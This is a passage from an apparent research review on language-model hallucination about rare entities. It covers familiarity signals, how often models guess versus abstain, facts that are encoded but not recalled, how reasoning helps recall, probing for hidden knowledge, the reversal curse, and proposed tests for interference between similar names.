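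### Whether similar names set off the familiarity signal

Interference could affect whether a model answers if an unknown name seems familiar because it resembles known ones. Suppose a name's familiarity is the sum of its key's overlaps with all stored keys, each multiplied by the strength of the stored name. A rare real name with a strength of 1 and no close neighbours scores about 1. An invented name that overlaps by 0.7 with a celebrity's name of strength 5 scores 3.5. The model might then answer a question about the invented person but decline to answer one about the real person. This is conjecture, although GPT-4.1's false alarms to recombined pairs in its prompt fit a similar sum.

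The Bielik results offer weak support. If obscure real athletes and invented ones were equally unfamiliar to the models, the models' familiarity scores should separate the two groups at about chance level, which is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figures were 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka suggests that the models may be partly familiar with the forms of real names, but the difference could also come from spelling. In the later study, a classifier given only letter sequences reached 0.79 when separating real names from invented ones.

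Other evidence suggests that a model can treat a name as unknown even when it resembles a familiar one. "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity direction, although it differs from "Michael Jordan" by only one letter, and Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained on "Michael Batkin" despite the common first name. However, these are single examples, and an extra letter can change how a name is split into tokens, which may make its key quite unlike the original's.

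The relation in the question also affects whether a model guesses. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. In one case, a model placed the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. For each relation, the team measured how well a single linear map turned the vectors of real subjects into the vectors of their answers. Models guessed more often on relations that the map fitted well, such as a landmark's country, than on those it fitted poorly, such as a company's chief executive. The correlation between fit and guessing rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models.

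Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared map can produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one the model has never encountered. This resembles the crosstalk that an unfamiliar name may cause in an associative memory. The evidence is correlational, and some relations may have common answers that are easy to guess. The team's controls only partly address this concern.

A direct test would use invented names that resemble famous ones to varying degrees. If overlap triggers the familiarity signal, then the more closely a name resembles a famous one, the stronger the signal should be and the larger the share of questions the model should answer.

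### Models that guess and models that abstain

A model can also represent a name as unfamiliar and answer anyway. Brzezinka tested Gemma-4-12B and one model each from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families. The last three never abstained in 1,600 answers, although a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones fairly well using the models' internal vectors. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52–64% of its answers about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of those about cities. This suggests that its training made it especially likely to abstain when asked about people. When it did answer, it was still wrong about 90% of the entities.

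*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar division between models that often decline to describe little-known people and "fluent hallucinators" that always produce a confident biography.

Two models with similar knowledge can have very different error rates, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini do. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of entities correctly. Llama described 30% incorrectly and abstained on the other 31%, while Gemma described almost 59% incorrectly and abstained on less than 3%.

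The leading models of late 2026 differ even more. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, to measure how often a model guesses on the questions it does not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models were not all run at the same effort setting, which may account for some of the variation.

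The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

confabulation rate = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

If two models each answered 60% of questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 59% would answer 23.6% of all questions wrongly, and one with a rate of 4% would answer only 1.6% wrongly. How often a model confabulates therefore depends on its answering policy as well as its memory.

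The guessing rate counts every wrong answer as a guess, including those the model gives with high confidence, so it reflects more than the model's policy. Interference can also raise the rate by making a wrong answer look well supported. A model with a low rate may abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. Still, it is hard to make up for frequent guessing by improving memory alone. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would have to answer about 97% of questions correctly to bring its wrong answers down to 1.6%.

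## How to tell a failure of recall from missing knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the fact or may have failed to retrieve it. Checking whether the training data contained the fact helps only partly, because training on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model stores it. To identify a recall failure, researchers need a second measurement, in which the model produces the fact when recall is made easier or its internal activity suggests that the weights hold it.

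### Ten questions about each fact

Nitay Calderon and colleagues built a test of this kind for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. Both supply the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name.
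- Four questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist and two reverse questions ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational.
- The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either encoding question are right. It counts as known only if more than half are right for all four questions asked without the passage. The models answered those four questions both with and without reasoning first, but they answered the encoding questions only without reasoning, so that they could not work out the missing name.

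| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

(The rows leave out the few facts, under 1%, that a model knew with reasoning despite failing the encoding test.)

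Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Larger Gemma 3 models encoded far more facts, but the share of facts they encoded and could not recall also grew.

Gemini 3 Pro's recall dropped more than its encoding when facts were rare. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The model encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. It therefore lacked 5.5% of the rare facts, and had encoded another 35% or so but failed to recall them directly. Recall failures made up roughly six in seven of its failures on rare facts.

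Part of this contrast may come from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose its chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, is 95% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, and that the outcomes are independent. It would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but know only 81% and 63%. Outcomes for the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but a comparison with equally strict tests would be more convincing. On the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17.1% of the facts it had encoded.

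### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A passage can also help a model guess. The text about Love and Money mentions Glasgow, 1985 and three other members of the band, so a model that never stored the bassist's name might infer it from other facts it stored about Scottish musicians. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select the facts and instructed it to avoid guessable answers. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts by this test, so the passages alone rarely reveal the answer.

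But a frontier model knows much more than Gemma 3 1B, so its 98% could include more correct guesses. A stronger control would use passages about events after a model's training data ended. The model can't have encoded those facts, so its score would show how often it can pass the test by guessing.

WikiProfile's restriction to Wikipedia matters more for rare entities. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data, and even its least viewed pages cover subjects that have their own article. The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation is probably rarer than most facts in WikiProfile. The finding that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in WikiProfile therefore doesn't show that they encode nearly all rare facts.

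### Recovering facts through reasoning

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gain was larger for rare facts than for popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 20 points compared with 11.

These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Reasoning might also make the eight answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of them is right, but greater variety cannot explain why the models trained to reason became more consistently correct. The Gemma 3 models, which were prompted to reason rather than trained to, became less consistent.

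In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions from three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once, even when allowed many attempts. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the chance nearly doubled.

Some of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on its content. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult short questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it was 55.4% compared with 45.7%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for further computation. The model's actual reasoning still helped more than the repeated sentence.

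Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts. The team extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This helped much more than filler of similar length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler. The list also rules out nine candidates, so this example involves some inference as well as a better cue.

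Related facts can mislead a model if it recalls them incorrectly. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

Models may not yet make full use of this ability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. The 2026 paper also used reinforcement learning to improve their recall.

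### Looking for the answer inside the network

Researchers can also look for traces of the right answer in a model's internal activity. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, using versions of Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They converted the output of each feed-forward layer at the subject's last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary. If the right answer never reached the top 1%, they concluded that the early layers had failed to supply the knowledge. If it did, they concluded that the later attention layers had failed to select it.

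Failures to select the answer made up 78% of errors in Llama 2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. In these cases, the wrong answer was more strongly associated with the subject than the right one (1.69 compared with 1.17, by the inner product of their input vectors). That fits interference, but the wrong answer also had the stronger association in the other group of errors, at 0.81 compared with 0.47. The 1% threshold is also loose, since it includes 320 tokens in Llama 2, and a common answer such as a large country could be among them even if the model had stored nothing about the subject.

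Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a more demanding test. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. A linear classifier, trained on other questions, then scored every answer from the model's internal vectors. The measure of knowledge is

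K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the classifier's scores than with any score based on the model's output probabilities. K was 40% higher with the classifier on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

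One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. By output probability, "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. The classifier ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K was 1.

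A classifier identifying the right answer is weaker evidence of storage than the model producing it, because the classifier is given each candidate, which can act as a cue. In the Volvo case, a classifier could also favour the right answers just because "Volvo" appears in the question.

For rare entities, small models often seem to make little use of the name. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. An example is placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that many texts link to him.

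For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. An error caused by a strong neighbour with a similar name would depend on the name, so this result suggests that such neighbours cause few errors about rare entities in models of this size. However, the threshold is strict, so an error that depends moderately on the name still counts as unassociated. Models of this size also lack many facts that frontier models hold. Gemma 3 12B, for example, encoded only 64% of the WikiProfile facts.

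Associated errors may be the hardest to prevent through abstention, because the network's internal activity when it makes them resembles its activity during correct recall. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it had answered wrongly. It then declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

### A recall failure is not proof of interference

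If a model gives the right answer after reading the source passage and a wrong one without it, the question was a worse cue than the passage. The reason may be interference, or that the question doesn't match the form in which the model learned the fact. The reversal curse is the best-studied case of such a mismatch.

The reversal curse is a model's failure to answer a question in the opposite order from the one it learned. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it for facts that link A to B by a relation with a valid inverse from B to A. For example, a model that learned to answer "Bobby Paterson" when asked who formed Love and Money may fail to say which band Bobby Paterson formed.

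The simple associative memory shows why this needs no competing fact. Training on the band's membership adds the table u_Paterson k_bandᵀ to the weights. A question about the band presents k_band and retrieves Paterson. A question about Paterson presents k_Paterson instead, and the table returns

u_Paterson (k_band · k_Paterson)

If the two keys are perpendicular, the result is zero. Even if they overlap, it points to Paterson rather than to the band. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified transformer. Training only in the forward direction leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the right answer has a margin of zero even though no other fact has displaced it.

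Experiments also suggest that these failures depend on the order of the training text. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions. The study also rules out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause.

This affects the WikiProfile results, which count a fact as known only if the model can answer the reverse questions. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures occurred only on reverse questions. Interference may contribute to some of these failures, but a missing reverse link would be enough to explain them.

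Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a recall failure because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But the options can help a model answer without a stored link from Paterson, the name in the question, to his band. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and compare him with Paterson. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that had learned to answer in both directions and found signs that they store each direction as a separate entry. If so, a model trained in one direction has the fact but lacks the entry for the other direction, and its failure is partly missing knowledge.

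A poor cue and interference can also combine to cause a recall failure. Suppose a question's key overlaps by 0.4 with the key under which the model stored the fact, so the right answer scores 0.4 instead of 1. The model still answers correctly if no other answer scores higher. If a neighbour's answer scores 0.5, the model gets the question wrong. It would have answered correctly with a better cue or without the neighbour.

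### Tests that would point to interference

Interference predicts more specific errors than recall failure in general. Adding or removing similar facts should affect recall, and the wrong answer should belong to a similar entity, usually one that is more frequent in the training data. If one such entity causes most of the interference, the model should also make the same error on most attempts.

The table applies these tests to the Volvo question. "Poor cue" means the model has stored the fact, but the question doesn't match how the model learned it.

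| Test | Interference from the BMW engine | Fact not stored | Poor cue | Done for this question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a passage about the bus that stops before its maker | Right answer returns | No improvement, unless the passage helps the model guess | Right answer returns | No |
| Find the source of the wrong answer | BMW, maker of the other B58 | A common manufacturer | No particular source | Yes, BMW |
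| Ask many times | Mostly BMW | Varied answers or one common company | Varied answers or one common company | Yes, BMW at 0.76 |
| Ask about an equally rare Volvo bus with a unique number | Fewer errors | As many errors | As many errors | No |
| Train on more text about the engine and the same text about the bus | More errors | Little change | Little change | No |
| Train without the text about the engine | Right answer returns | Model still lacks the fact | Little change | No |

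The two completed tests favour interference. A model that knew nothing about the bus could have copied "Volvo" from the question and been right, so the number B58 probably led it to BMW. The wording may have contributed, since asking which company produces a Volvo suggests a company other than Volvo. Gekhman and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate hidden knowledge, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

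Larger studies of wrong answers give a less clear picture. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many Wikipedia language editions cover it. About 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the right ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half would be more popular if right and wrong answers were drawn at random from the same pool.

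ChatGPT's wrong directors had a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right ones, so it was not simply naming famous directors. Its wrong birthplaces, however, had a median of 186, compared with 75 for the right ones, and only 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct. The model kept naming the same well-known cities, which looks more like guessing a common answer than recalling a similar player's birthplace. To test for interference, researchers would need to check whether the wrong director made a film with a similar title, or whether the wrong city is the birthplace of a player with a similar name.

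A wrong answer of the right type is even weaker evidence. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports a 69% rate of wrong answers in the right category and attributes them to facts sharing the same weights. But a model that answers from the relation alone would make the same kind of error. The tests with pairs of similar scientists are stronger evidence, because models chose the wrong scientist despite knowing the deciding facts, but the prompts named the competitor.

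Researchers have varied the number of neighbours only in artificial settings. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used invented places, and Zhang and colleagues used invented statements. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) found that forgetting depended on the number of competing memories, but its memories were text embeddings in an external store rather than facts in a model's weights. None of these studies counted the neighbours of real rare entities that a model learned about in pretraining.

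The evidence on removing a neighbour is also indirect, because none of the works described here retrained a model without a rare entity's strongest neighbour. Kandpal and colleagues did retrain a model without certain documents, but those documents contained the right answers. CoDA amplifies a neglected word and self-distillation limits changes in the model's output, so both can restore right answers without showing which stored fact interfered.

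Repeating a question is easy, but the answers are hard to interpret. Varied answers, such as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, suggest that no single neighbour was dominant. A stable error could come from a strong neighbour, a common default answer or a shortage of memory. It can even come from crosstalk among many weak neighbours, because the weights stay the same between attempts. Asking the same question about a different name would at least show whether the error is a default answer.

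Researchers could run the missing tests on models with public training data. In the labelled Wikipedia text of Gottesman and colleagues, for example, they could select rare facts that appear in equally many passages, count the similar names around each one and compare the error rates. They could then retrain the model without the strongest of these neighbours and see which answers change. Gottesman and colleagues' models are small, so retraining them is affordable, but the result might not hold for a frontier model.
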